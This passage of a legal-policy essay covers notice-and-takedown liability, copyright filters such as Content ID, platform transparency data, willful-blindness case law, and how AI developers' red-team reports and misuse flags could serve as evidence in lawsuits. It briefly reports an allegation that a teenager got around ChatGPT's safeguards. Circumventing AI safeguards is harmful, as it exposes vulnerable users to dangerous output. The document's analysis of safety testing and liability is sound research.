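The most detailed look inside these companies is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, who surveyed and interviewed 29 online services and interviewed six major senders of copyright notices. They began with the 100 most visited websites in the US and asked respondents to suggest others. The sample wasn't random and left out sites notorious for piracy. Fifteen of the services had fewer than 100 employees, and eight had at least 500. Nearly everyone insisted on confidentiality, often because they feared lawsuits.

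The services fell into three overlapping groups.

| Group | Notices received | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| "DMCA Classic" | Usually dozens or hundreds a year | Staff read the notices and decide |
| "DMCA Auto" | Tens of thousands to millions a year | Software removes most reported items, and staff see only a few |
| "DMCA Plus" | Large numbers, or a fear of them | Filters uploads, blocks copies, or lets trusted copyright owners delete files themselves |

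Only nine of the 29 used any of the automated measures. The other 20, including some large companies, still worked by hand. Public reports from that period are consistent with this. In 2014, the foundation that runs Wikipedia received 21 takedown requests and rejected 76% of them, while Reddit received 176 and rejected 62%.

A filter would have made little sense for many of these services. One company that used a filter estimated that it paid about $25,000 a month for commercial software. At that price, a service that received 100 notices a year would spend $3,000 per notice, even if the filter prevented them all.

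A site that receives few notices may still have a lot of infringement. Some of the services that handled notices by hand suspected that copyright owners hadn't noticed them yet, and one described having "flown under the radar". Critics of takedown rules worry about this situation.

Services that used software to process notices mostly received them from copyright owners who used software to search the web and send notices in bulk. To see how good such notices were, Urban and colleagues had law graduates check a random sample from 108 million requests, nearly all of them to Google's web search. About 4% of the sample named a work that clearly didn't match the material targeted, and another 28% were questionable for other reasons. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70% were questionable, largely because one person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample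 and none of hers concerned copyright.

This kind of automation speeds up removal but doesn't prevent anything. It can even weaken a site's incentive for prevention, because De Chiara and colleagues' model implies that a filter saves a site less when software processes each notice at almost no cost.

### Why some services filtered

One service said it filtered because it feared liability. It knew the law didn't require a filter, but it thought that the DMCA left "too much uncertainty" and that the risk was "potentially catastrophic".

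US copyright law makes that fear easy to understand. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Suppose a court denies the safe harbor to a music site and finds it liable for hosting unauthorized copies of 10,000 songs. At $30,000 a song, the site would owe $300 million, and a filter that costs $300,000 a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such a judgment by 0.1 percentage points. At $750 a song, the site would owe $7.5 million, and the filter would have to reduce the chance by four percentage points.

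The hypothetical firm that refused to buy a $20 million safeguard could always stay inside the safe harbor by handling reports promptly. Real services were less sure that they could. They therefore invested in filters partly to protect themselves from the ordinary copyright liability they would face outside the safe harbor, and they might have invested less if it had been more dependable.

Services had other motives besides liability. Some told Urban and colleagues that they wanted a better balance between copyright owners and users, and some wanted to regain the control over disputes that they had lost because of bulk notices. Others wanted fewer notices. In 2011, five large US internet access providers agreed to pass warnings to customers accused of file-sharing, in exchange for a limit on how many notices the participating copyright owners could send. One provider said the number of notices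 it received fell from a million a year to around 100,000.

The services that didn't filter objected mainly to the cost and to the risk of blocking lawful speech. Smaller companies also worried that filtering would become an unofficial requirement for the safe harbor, and that only their largest competitors could afford it.

Companies can face pressure without a lawsuit, as did a music site that the researchers call SoundLocker (a pseudonym). The site let artists distribute their own songs, but other users uploaded music they didn't own. SoundLocker said it removed everything the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) reported. But the RIAA also sent notices about the site to Google's search engine, and Google then suspended the account through which SoundLocker earned its advertising revenue.

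SoundLocker asked the RIAA how to get into good standing and agreed to let the association delete files directly and to install Audible Magic, a commercial filter that cost a third of its advertising revenue. The notices nearly stopped. In 2013, SoundLocker dropped the filter to save money, and within about two months the RIAA was sending Google thousands of requests a week about the site. Google closed the advertising account again, with $400,000 still in it. SoundLocker's chief executive said that almost all of these requests were wrong or useless, but that he "didn't have 10 million dollars to file a lawsuit". The company survived without the filter, at a fraction of its former size.

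SoundLocker's safe harbor was of little use here because the threat was to its income, not its legal position. The company took preventive measures under a takedown rule, but the rule didn't give it the incentive to do so.

Company size also affects how firms respond to copyright law. For *A Tale of Two Legal Regimes*, Hinze (2019) interviewed current and former legal and policy staff at a range of online services. Companies that had adopted the DMCA's procedures had organized staff and training around notice and takedown. Those with more resources also studied the risk in different countries and designed or changed products to reduce their copyright liability. Those with less money relied on the safe harbor.

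Hinze's findings fit the idea that a takedown rule leads companies to build complaint departments, and to add prevention only if they can afford it. But designing a product to reduce liability doesn't always make it safer. A company can lower its legal risk by leaving a feature out in one country, which does nothing for people harmed elsewhere. Lawyers may also be inclined to see law as the reason for decisions that engineers or salespeople would explain differently.

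### Content ID

YouTube's Content ID is the most important filter any platform built under section 512. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference copy of a song or film, and software converts it into a fingerprint, a set of numbers that describes how the work sounds or looks. Content ID compares users' uploads with these fingerprints. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, runs ads on it and collects the revenue, or leaves it alone and tracks its audience, depending on what the owner chose in advance.

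Simpler systems compare files by hash, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. A hash misses a song if somebody adds a second of silence or changes the pitch slightly, but a fingerprint can often still match it. Fingerprints aren't perfect either, and YouTube describes users who mirror a video, frame it or shift its colors to avoid a match.

YouTube launched its copyright filter in October 2007, seven months after Viacom, the owner of MTV and Paramount, sued it for $1 billion. Viacom sought no damages for the period after early 2008, when the filter was in place. An appeals court later held that general awareness of infringement wasn't enough to end YouTube's safe harbor, and the case settled in 2014.

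Viacom's lawsuit probably sped up YouTube's work on a filter, but it can't be the only reason YouTube built one. In September 2006, six months before Viacom sued, YouTube signed a licensing deal with Warner Music and promised technology that would identify the label's music and track royalties. Other music companies were threatening to sue at the time, so YouTube already had both commercial and legal reasons to build a filter.

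The system cost at least $60 million to develop, according to a Google lawyer's testimony to Congress that Urban and colleagues cite. One well-informed interviewee thought the full cost was several times that. YouTube now says it has invested "hundreds of millions of dollars" in its copyright tools.

Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, or 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The takedown form and YouTube's other tools accounted for the remaining 13 million or so. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of the Content ID claims and won about two-thirds of those disputes. Only 4,454 copyright owners used Content ID, while more than 295,000 used the takedown form. YouTube restricts access to Content ID because it fears abuse, so most people who want something removed still have to find it and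 complain.

These figures are a weaker reply to the critics than they first seem, because Content ID also benefits YouTube commercially. The law required YouTube to act only on complaints, yet the company spent heavily on finding infringement itself. But copyright owners chose to earn money from more than 90% of the claims, so in most cases the video stayed up and they received its advertising revenue, with YouTube taking a share. By the end of 2024, Content ID had paid copyright owners more than $12 billion. YouTube also keeps videos that it might otherwise have to delete.

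Content ID is therefore as much a sales system as a safeguard. One video site told Urban and colleagues that YouTube had a large advantage because it could host a wedding video with a popular song in it and pay the song's owner, which the smaller site couldn't do. An AI developer might make a similar deal with a record label or film studio. It can't do so with a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image, because she wants the image removed.

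YouTube also does some prevention that doesn't bring in advertising money. It voluntarily offers a form of notice-and-staydown, in which copyright owners who report a video can ask YouTube to block new copies. YouTube says it stopped more than four million such uploads in the second half of 2023.

Google's search engine is a useful comparison because the same parent company runs it under the same statute. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that it processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025. Van der Sar's *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* found that copyright owners had reported another 3.4 billion links in about seven months of 2026. Many of the reported links weren't in Google's index in the first place.

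Google's search engine has received billions of notices but hasn't built a filter like Content ID, which YouTube built when it was facing lawsuits and negotiating licenses. Google does lower the ranking of sites that attract many valid notices, which is a mild form of prevention, but it still handles an enormous number of links one by one. This suggests that the cost of handling complaints isn't enough to make a company filter, though the comparison is imperfect. A search engine doesn't store the films it links to, so it can't fingerprint them as easily, and it has no video to keep online or advertising revenue from that video to share.

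### Removals without a legal complaint

For evidence beyond copyright, the best source is the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which is public and was created under the EU's Digital Services Act. Online platforms must explain each decision to restrict a user's material and send a record of it to the database. As of September 2026, it showed 3.8 billion records over six months from 367 platforms, which made 43% of the decisions without human involvement.

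In the second half of 2025, platforms labeled 3.63 billion decisions, about 99% of the total, as taken on their own initiative, according to Maynard's analysis of the Commission's data in *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*. Google Shopping accounts for about 60% of those decisions, but the own-initiative share would still be about 97% without it.

In the Commission's reporting rules, "own initiative" covers every decision that didn't follow a government order or a formal notice of illegal content. If a user reports bullying that breaks a site's rules and the site deletes the post, it may count the deletion as its own initiative. So we can't conclude that platforms find 99% of harmful material before anybody complains. Maynard also found that platforms classify decisions very differently. Most called nearly all of theirs own-initiative, Snapchat attributed 72% to legal notices,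 and X attributed every one to some kind of notice.

The largest platforms also publish summary reports, which should match the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for eight social media platforms. The table gives the paper's counts for five of those platforms in the second half of 2025. The own-initiative figures cover breaches of the platforms' own terms, and the notice figures leave out a small number from officially approved "trusted flaggers".

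| Platform | Own initiative, database | Own initiative, company report | Legal notices, database | Legal notices, company report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 335 | 1,362 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| X | None | 20.9 million | None | 388,095 |

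LinkedIn's database entries suggest that about one action in seven followed a legal notice, while its own report suggests about one in 8,000. The two sources differ less for Facebook and TikTok, and both show roughly a thousand or more own-initiative actions for each one that followed a legal notice. Only huge errors could reverse that, so large platforms clearly do a great deal that no legal complaint requires.

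Platforms don't always act early, though. Pinterest's median time between an item's creation and the decision to restrict it was 372 days. A harmful picture can do most of its damage in a year, so removing it after that long is hard to call upfront prevention, even if the platform acted without a complaint.

The data are also a poor guide to what platforms miss. The largest platforms must report the recall of their automated systems, which is the share of violating items the systems catch. Facebook reported 52%, Instagram 73%, and X almost 99%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' videos, a figure so low that YouTube may have measured recall differently. These are the companies' own figures, and Trujillo and colleagues found that several platforms hadn't followed the instructions for reporting them.

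The database is limited evidence about takedown rules for two further reasons. First, the DSA already required the biggest platforms in 2025 to assess and reduce certain risks in advance. Second, nearly all the own-initiative decisions enforced the platforms' terms, not the law. Those terms ban a lot of lawful material that drives away customers, such as spam and nudity, and a platform would want to remove much of it under any liability rule.

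### Searching for child sexual abuse images

US law has a different rule for child sexual abuse images. A service that learns of one must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. But the statute expressly doesn't require services to search for them. One reason is that if the government forced companies to search private files, a defendant could argue that the company had acted as a government agent and that the evidence came from an unconstitutional, warrantless search.

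This rule gives a firm some reason not to look, since it must file a report and keep records for every image it finds. Many companies search anyway, usually by comparing files with a list of hashes of known images. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a tool for this that can recognize an image even after somebody has resized it or made other small changes. Microsoft lets qualifying organizations use it for free.

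The results vary widely by company. NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023. Facebook sent 17.8 million of them, Instagram 11.4 million and Google about 1.5 million, while Apple sent 267 reports. Apple announced a plan in 2021 to check photos as customers uploaded them to iCloud, but dropped it the following year after critics warned that governments could use the same technology to search for other things.

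Report counts are a rough measure of effort. A social network where strangers share pictures will have more to find than a storage service, and a company can't scan messages that only its users can decrypt. Counting methods also affect the total, which fell to 20.5 million in 2024 partly because NCMEC had begun letting companies combine related reports. These factors probably don't explain the whole difference between 267 reports and more than a million.

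Scanning for child-abuse images is the best evidence that firms will prevent harm even when the law doesn't require them to search and they earn nothing from it. But this case is unusually favorable, because the basic tool is cheap, almost nobody defends the material, and a company that tolerated it would disgust its customers. Even so, one of the world's richest companies decided against scanning its photo storage. The tool also recognizes only images that have already been identified, so it would miss most new images from an AI generator. Catching those requires a classifier, which makes more mistakes.

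### Which pressures mattered most

Advertisers can push a platform to prevent harm where the law doesn't. In 2017, major brands stopped advertising on YouTube after their ads appeared next to extremist videos. Section 230 protected YouTube from most US claims over such videos, but by the end of that year YouTube was using machine learning to find them, and Google had promised to have more than 10,000 people working on harmful content. European governments were also threatening new laws at the time, so pressure from advertisers may not have been the only cause.

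Platforms also have a reason to moderate because they need to keep their users. As defenders of immunity point out, a site full of scams and violent videos would lose viewers whether or not anyone could sue it. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos for breaking its community guidelines in the second half of 2025.

Lawsuits and licensing explain copyright filters more convincingly than the cost of notices does. Services that filtered said they feared liability, and YouTube built Content ID, which now earns money for everyone involved, while facing lawsuits and negotiations. The cost of notices seems to better explain automated complaint desks, although Urban and colleagues suspected that services often moved from these desks to filters. They had too few cases to be sure.

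These causes can't be separated with much confidence because they tend to affect the same companies. A site that hosts popular music attracts notices, legal threats, licensing offers and advertisers all at once, while a site that hosts knitting patterns may attract none of them. Comparing the two would therefore reveal very little about the effect of section 512.

A proper test would compare similar platforms in the same period, some under a takedown rule and others under immunity, negligence or strict liability. American hosts have all had the same copyright rule since 1998. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether YouTube would have built Content ID to sell licenses even under blanket immunity, or whether strict liability would have made it build a filter before it opened in 2005 or kept it from opening at all.

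Interviews have a related weakness, because they reach only companies still in business. Urban and colleagues couldn't interview any service that had closed because it couldn't afford a filter or a lawsuit. Leaving out such services makes the industry as a whole look better able to cope than it was.

The record shows that platforms do some prevention under a takedown rule, but it is much weaker evidence that they do enough. A firm that bought only the cheap safeguards would still spend substantial sums on prevention, and an outsider could not easily see the expensive ones it had turned down.

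## Whether firms avoid looking because knowledge brings liability

A takedown rule may discourage firms from looking for harms, which is worse than failing to reward prevention. If a firm becomes liable for a harm once it knows about it, searching for harms creates liability that the firm could have avoided by not searching. Section 230, passed after the Prodigy ruling, solved this problem for most claims, but a host's protection under copyright law still depends on what the host knows.

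### A $5 million search

Suppose a firm could spend $5 million on monitoring that would find 50 continuing harms, each of which will cost a victim $1 million unless stopped. The firm can stop 40 of them, but it becomes liable for the other 10 because it now knows about them. Monitoring therefore prevents $40 million in harm but costs the firm $15 million, while not monitoring costs it nothing.

The table shows how the choice changes under other rules, assuming that every victim with a valid claim sues and wins.

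| Rule | Cost of looking | Cost of not looking |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for harms the firm knows about | $15 million | $0 |
| The same, but knowledge from a voluntary search doesn't count | $5 million | $0 |
| Negligence, if reasonable care includes the search | $5 million | $40 million |
| Strict liability | $15 million | $50 million |

Protecting the search isn't enough to make the firm search, because searching still costs $5 million and earns nothing. The penalty for knowing changes the firm's decision only if it expects some other benefit from searching, such as keeping customers, worth between $5 million and $15 million. Under negligence, a firm that doesn't search owes damages only for the 40 harms that the search would have let it stop. Under strict liability, the firm owes damages for the 10 remaining harms whether or not it knows about them, so it gains nothing from not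 knowing.

The penalty also depends on how many of the harms the firm can stop. A host can usually delete what it finds, but an AI developer may discover that its model sometimes gives dangerous advice and have no reliable way to prevent it. If the firm could stop only 20 of the 50 harms, looking would cost it $35 million under the first rule.

Courts can make ignorance less attractive by applying the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as a form of knowledge. Looking would be cheaper for a firm if refusing to look carried more than a 30% chance of having to pay for all 50 harms.

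### *Viacom v. YouTube*

*Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, is the leading decision on what a host must know before it loses its copyright safe harbor. The plaintiffs sued over about 79,000 clips that appeared on YouTube between 2005 and 2008. YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that such estimates weren't enough on their own to remove the safe harbor, because the statute concerns knowledge of specific infringing items. It reasoned that a site can't remove material promptly without knowing which items infringe.

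The court required red-flag knowledge to be as specific as actual knowledge. A site has actual knowledge if it believes that a particular clip infringes. It has red-flag knowledge if it knows facts that would make the infringement obvious to a reasonable person, even if nobody at the site has drawn that conclusion.

A firm can therefore estimate how much of its material is infringing without much legal risk, but listing the infringing items is legally risky unless it acts on the list. In March 2006, YouTube's cofounder Jawed Karim wrote a report naming several television shows whose clips were on the site. He thought YouTube "would benefit from preemptively removing content that is blatantly illegal". The Second Circuit thought a jury could infer from the report that Karim had found specific clips and believed they were infringing, so the report in which he recommended removing such content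 became evidence against the company.

But YouTube risked liability by leaving the clips up after finding them. If it had removed them promptly, it would have kept its legal protection. In one of the less sympathetic emails, another cofounder, Steve Chen, wanted to leave up a CNN clip of a space shuttle until CNN's lawyers sent a letter.

The court also held that willful blindness could count as knowledge of specific infringements. A firm is willfully blind if it is aware of a high probability that something is true and consciously avoids confirming it. Merely failing to monitor isn't enough, because under section 512(m) a site's protection can't depend on monitoring. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge, who ruled for YouTube in 2013. He found neither knowledge of the specific infringements nor willful blindness, according to Midpage's case summary, *Viacom International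 Inc. v. YouTube*.

### Filters and human moderators

Veoh, a smaller video site, used hashes and the commercial filter Audible Magic to block infringing uploads, but some still got through, according to Midpage's *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. Shelter Capital Partners LLC*. Universal Music Group (UMG) sued without first identifying any specific infringing video to Veoh. UMG argued that Veoh must have known about the infringement because it hosted videos tagged as music and bought search ads on the names of UMG's artists. UMG also thought Veoh should have used notices from the recording industry's trade association to look for other videos by the same artists.

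In *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners*, the Ninth Circuit rejected these arguments and let Veoh keep its safe harbor. It considered copyright owners better placed to recognize their own works. UMG owned some of Britney Spears's songs, for example, but Veoh had permission from Sony BMG to stream Sony BMG's videos of her. Searching for a reported artist and removing everything found could therefore have taken down lawful videos. The court did warn that a service can't "willfully bury its head in the sand".

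Veoh kept its safe harbor even though its filter was imperfect, which is reassuring for firms that want to filter. A filter that blocks files automatically also creates little knowledge that could make a firm liable, because it acts on what it finds. But the court would have protected Veoh without a filter too, so the ruling gave other sites no new reason to install one.

Human review is riskier. LiveJournal, a blogging platform, hosted a popular celebrity gossip community called Oh No They Didn't! Its moderators, nearly all volunteers, read users' submissions and published about a third of them. They looked for exciting news and checked for copyright infringement, pornography and harassment. LiveJournal had hired one moderator to lead the community full-time because it wanted to earn advertising revenue there.

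Mavrix, a celebrity photography company, sued LiveJournal over 20 photographs posted on its site. Mavrix hadn't sent a takedown notice, and LiveJournal removed the posts once it was sued. In *Mavrix Photographs, LLC v. LiveJournal, Inc.* (2017), the Ninth Circuit reversed a ruling for LiveJournal and sent the case back for trial. If the moderators who reviewed posts were LiveJournal's agents, the company might be responsible for posting the photographs, and section 512(c) wouldn't protect it. The court also wanted a jury to consider whether the infringement would have been obvious from a watermark bearing Mavrix's web address, which a moderator who looked at the photograph would likely see.

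Project DISCO's *The Ninth Circuit’s Erroneous Discouragement of Moderators in Mavrix v. LiveJournal* criticizes the Ninth Circuit for its hostility to substantive review. Another appeals court had earlier protected a property website whose staff checked that users' photographs showed real estate, but the Ninth Circuit considered that check only "cursory". The law firm CDAS concludes that websites "must walk a fine line" in using moderators.

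The facts were unusual, though, because LiveJournal's moderators were choosing entertaining stories for a page the company wanted to make money from. That is closer to editing a magazine than to checking posts for safety. The court also left a jury to decide whether the moderators were LiveJournal's agents. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise a site to let posts appear automatically and review them afterward, which would reduce the legal risk but give harmful posts time to spread.

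### How specific should knowledge be?

The U.S. Copyright Office (2020) told two senators that courts had set too high a standard for red-flag knowledge, "effectively removing it from the statute in some cases". It believes Congress meant services to act when they have enough information to suggest that infringement is likely, even if nobody has sent a valid notice. It asked Congress to clarify the difference between actual and red-flag knowledge, and suggested a reasonableness standard that accounts for a service's sophistication and technology.

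The Copyright Office had a similar complaint about willful blindness. *Courts Have Construed DMCA Too Favorably for Online Providers, Copyright Office Says* (Kumar, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) quotes its view that courts require more than "the criminal willful blindness standard". The Office objected that courts demand evidence about specific infringing files even when a service may know that users are infringing a specific work. For example, a site might know that people keep uploading episodes of *South Park* without knowing which files contain them.

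The courts reply that a service can't remove what it can't locate. The Second Circuit thought a looser standard would create a vague duty to take "commercially reasonable steps", which the statute doesn't contain. This is a good reading of a law built around removal, but it is a weaker argument about what the law should be, because whether a site can locate copies depends partly on whether it chooses to look. For example, a site that has a fingerprint of a *South Park* episode can find most copies by searching for them.

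Lowering the standard wouldn't necessarily make firms search more. If general awareness of a problem were enough for liability, the firm in the example would look, because it would probably owe damages for all 50 harms if it didn't and for only the 10 it couldn't stop if it did. But if courts only became more willing to find red flags in what a firm's reviewers had seen, the firm could lower its risk by having fewer reviewers.

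### *Cox v. Sony*

In March 2026, the Supreme Court greatly reduced the legal risk of knowing about other people's copyright infringement. The case involved Cox, which provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections associated with infringement. Cox sent warnings and temporarily suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion.

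In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox wasn't liable for contributing to its subscribers' copyright infringement. The seven-justice majority held that a service provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority "seemingly rejected" a knowledge-based test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

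If the firm in the example had the same protection, looking would cost it $5 million instead of $15 million. Not looking would still cost nothing, and if the firm did look, it could ignore what it found at no further cost. Justice Sotomayor made this point in a separate opinion. She thought the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete for internet access providers, because they no longer face a realistic risk of liability for their customers' infringement. In her view, Cox could now stop responding to notices.

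The ruling's implications for hosts are less clear. Cox couldn't see or delete what its subscribers shared, whereas a host stores the material. The justices also didn't consider vicarious liability, under which a company that profits directly from infringement it can control may be liable even without knowing about it. Several services told Urban and colleagues that they filtered or complied with notices partly because they feared liability outside the safe harbor. If lower courts apply *Cox* to hosts, that fear will weaken, and some hosts may spend less on prevention.

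The law firm Knobbe Martens writes in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* that *Cox* may have implications for generative AI. If a user asks an image generator for a copyrighted cartoon character, the developer could argue that the user is the infringer and that merely knowing about such requests doesn't make the developer liable. That argument would fail if a court decided that the developer had made the copy itself, because *Cox* concerns only liability for someone else's infringement.

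### Firms accused of limiting what they knew

These cases show why a firm might avoid looking, but not how often firms do. A firm that avoids knowledge for legal reasons has little incentive to write that down, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and whistleblowers.

YouTube briefly let users flag videos for copyright infringement in September 2005, then withdrew the option. In a court brief, Viacom (2013) quoted a cofounder explaining that "it's actually better if we don't have the link there at all" because copyright owners would then be responsible for sending notices. Viacom also alleged that YouTube reviewers checking videos for pornography or hate speech approved clips of *The Daily Show* that they could see came from Viacom. It said YouTube at first used Audible Magic only for companies that agreed to license their material.

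YouTube denied trying to avoid knowledge of infringement. It argued that viewers can recognize pornography on sight but can't tell whether an uploader had permission, so sworn notices from copyright owners were more reliable than flags from strangers. This explanation is reasonable, and the judge didn't find willful blindness, but the cofounder's message is still good evidence that legal responsibility was part of the decision. YouTube launched a copyright filter two years later, so any reluctance to look didn't last.

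In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, leaked internal studies, including some about Instagram's effects on teenagers. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had since reviewed, edited and sometimes blocked research on young people's safety in virtual reality. In documents they provided, researchers were advised to involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege might keep the findings confidential, or to avoid words such as "illegal". Meta called the allegations misleading and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

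In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's potential liability. She ruled that privilege didn't protect the communications. Meta said these were routine discussions between lawyers and clients, and that it hadn't deleted or destroyed any research findings.

The Meta evidence is more worrying than YouTube's because it suggests that legal advice affected safety research, not just the handling of pirated videos. But it doesn't show that a takedown rule caused this. The attorney general who brought the Washington case accused Meta of misleading consumers, and internal research can support such a claim by showing that a company knew its public statements were false. Fear of another leak could also explain some of the caution. The 180 approved studies show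 that Meta continued to do research, though the number reveals little about which questions its researchers could ask.

### Safety tests and flagged conversations as evidence

AI developers produce many records that could help a victim in court. A red-team report may describe the same failure that later injures somebody. A misuse monitor may flag a dangerous conversation months before an attack.

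Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that the company never ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he violated its terms by getting around its safeguards.

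The automated flags help his parents argue that OpenAI could have recognized the danger. But it is unclear when a company "knows" something that only its software has detected. If every automated flag counts as knowledge, a developer can reduce its liability by running fewer classifiers. If a flag counts only after an employee reads it, the developer has a reason to keep employees from reading them.

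A second case is closer to the $5 million example because OpenAI's staff did look. In June 2025, the company banned a user in British Columbia after its monitoring detected violent material. Staff considered telling the police but decided the account didn't meet the company's threshold for doing so. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. The family of a girl wounded in the attack sued, arguing that OpenAI had known enough to warn the authorities. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. That defense is much harder to make after employees have discussed a user's account.

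Car companies have faced the risk for decades that their own safety tests will be used against them in court. Before Ford sold the Pinto, its crash tests showed that the fuel tank could rupture in rear-end collisions. After a 1972 crash killed the driver and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, the tests became important evidence that Ford had knowingly sold a dangerous car. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

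But skipping the tests wouldn't necessarily have protected Ford from liability. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. That made them responsible for dangers they should have found, even if they hadn't looked. The companies were liable even though there was no evidence that they had tested how their products affected insulation workers.

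The argument that developers will avoid testing is therefore strongest under rules that depend on actual knowledge, such as a takedown rule or the actual-malice test for defaming public figures. It is weaker under negligence and product liability, although test records can still increase punitive damages there. Leading AI developers also publish reports of failures they found in their own models, which suggests that creating evidence is not their main fear, but the reports don't show which tests a developer decided not to run.

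Test records can help a developer too. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as an indication of how much care the people behind it took. A developer that had tested thoroughly and fixed what it found could cite its records in its defense, much as OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. But test records would hurt a developer that had found a serious fault and released the model unchanged.

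### Laws that protect testing

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already gives firms some protection. A victim can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective or the company negligent, so an AI developer can retrain a model after an accident without the change counting as an admission of fault. The rule doesn't cover tests run before the accident, which matter most for prevention.

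Developers can also run tests through their lawyers and claim attorney-client privilege. The privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a victim can still try to show that the model gives dangerous answers. Claiming privilege can also be bad for safety, because a report that only lawyers and a few executives may read won't help the engineers who have to fix the model, and sharing it with another developer could end the privilege.

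Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing AI systems with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime. A developer has a defense if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming. The state attorney general must give a developer 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

The Texas defense covers only violations of that law, which the attorney general alone can enforce. It wouldn't stop a grieving parent from suing for negligence and asking for the red-team report. The defense also has limited value because the law mostly targets intentional wrongdoing, so a developer that finds an accidental fault probably hasn't broken it.

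US lending law has a more useful model. Since 1996, banks have been able to test themselves for illegal discrimination, for example by sending people to pose as loan applicants, and keep the results out of discrimination lawsuits. If a test shows that a violation probably occurred, the bank must take appropriate corrective action to keep this protection. The protection doesn't cover ordinary loan files, and a bank loses it if it uses the test results in its own defense.

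A similar rule for AI could protect a red-team report only if the developer made a reasonable attempt to fix the problems it described. That condition would matter in a case like the Pinto's, where the victims needed Ford's tests to prove that the company knew about the danger. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable fix for a fault that training can reduce but not eliminate.

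A developer may break US law by prompting its image generator to find out whether it will make child sexual abuse images. Producing such images is a crime, and the law has no general exception for safety research. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorized testers check models for this ability.

In the example, a firm would still save $5 million by not looking, even if testing were completely protected. Arlen and Kraakman's high default penalty for firms that don't monitor would remove that saving.

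## What changed when the law moved from complaints to prevention

Since 2018, several governments have added heavier penalties to takedown rules or created duties to prevent harm before anyone complains. None of these changes was a clean experiment, but together they give some idea of what firms do once it is no longer enough to answer complaints.

"Prevention" can mean three different things, and a law can achieve one without the others. A platform may remove more of what users have already posted, get better at detecting harmful material before anyone reports it, or change the design of its product so that less harm occurs, for example by checking who its advertisers are. For an AI developer, the rough equivalents are blocking a reported output, running better classifiers, and training or releasing a model differently.

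### Germany's 24-hour rule

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, was still a takedown law, but a much stricter one than section 512. From January 2018, social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. They also had to provide a reporting button and publish figures twice a year. A network risked a fine of up to €50 million, but only for what the Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* describes as systemic failure to delete illegal content, not for missing a single post.

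*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) tests whether the law reduced hatred online, using 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". Google software scored each tweet for toxicity, roughly the share of readers who would find it rude or disrespectful. Among users whose earlier tweets had been in the most toxic quarter, toxicity fell by 19% of the average score, compared with the change among other users. Among followers of the far-right party AfD, it fell by 5%.

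The smaller figure is more convincing. People chosen for their unusually nasty past tweets will tend to look milder later whatever the law does, much as the student with the worst mark usually does better on the next test. Choosing people by the party they follow largely avoids this problem. The drop may also partly reflect tempers cooling after a campaign, because the researchers count from October 1, 2017, a week after a federal election. They cite earlier work that compared right-wing Twitter users in Germany with those in Austria and found a similar drop. That eases the concern about timing, since Austria held its own election that October.

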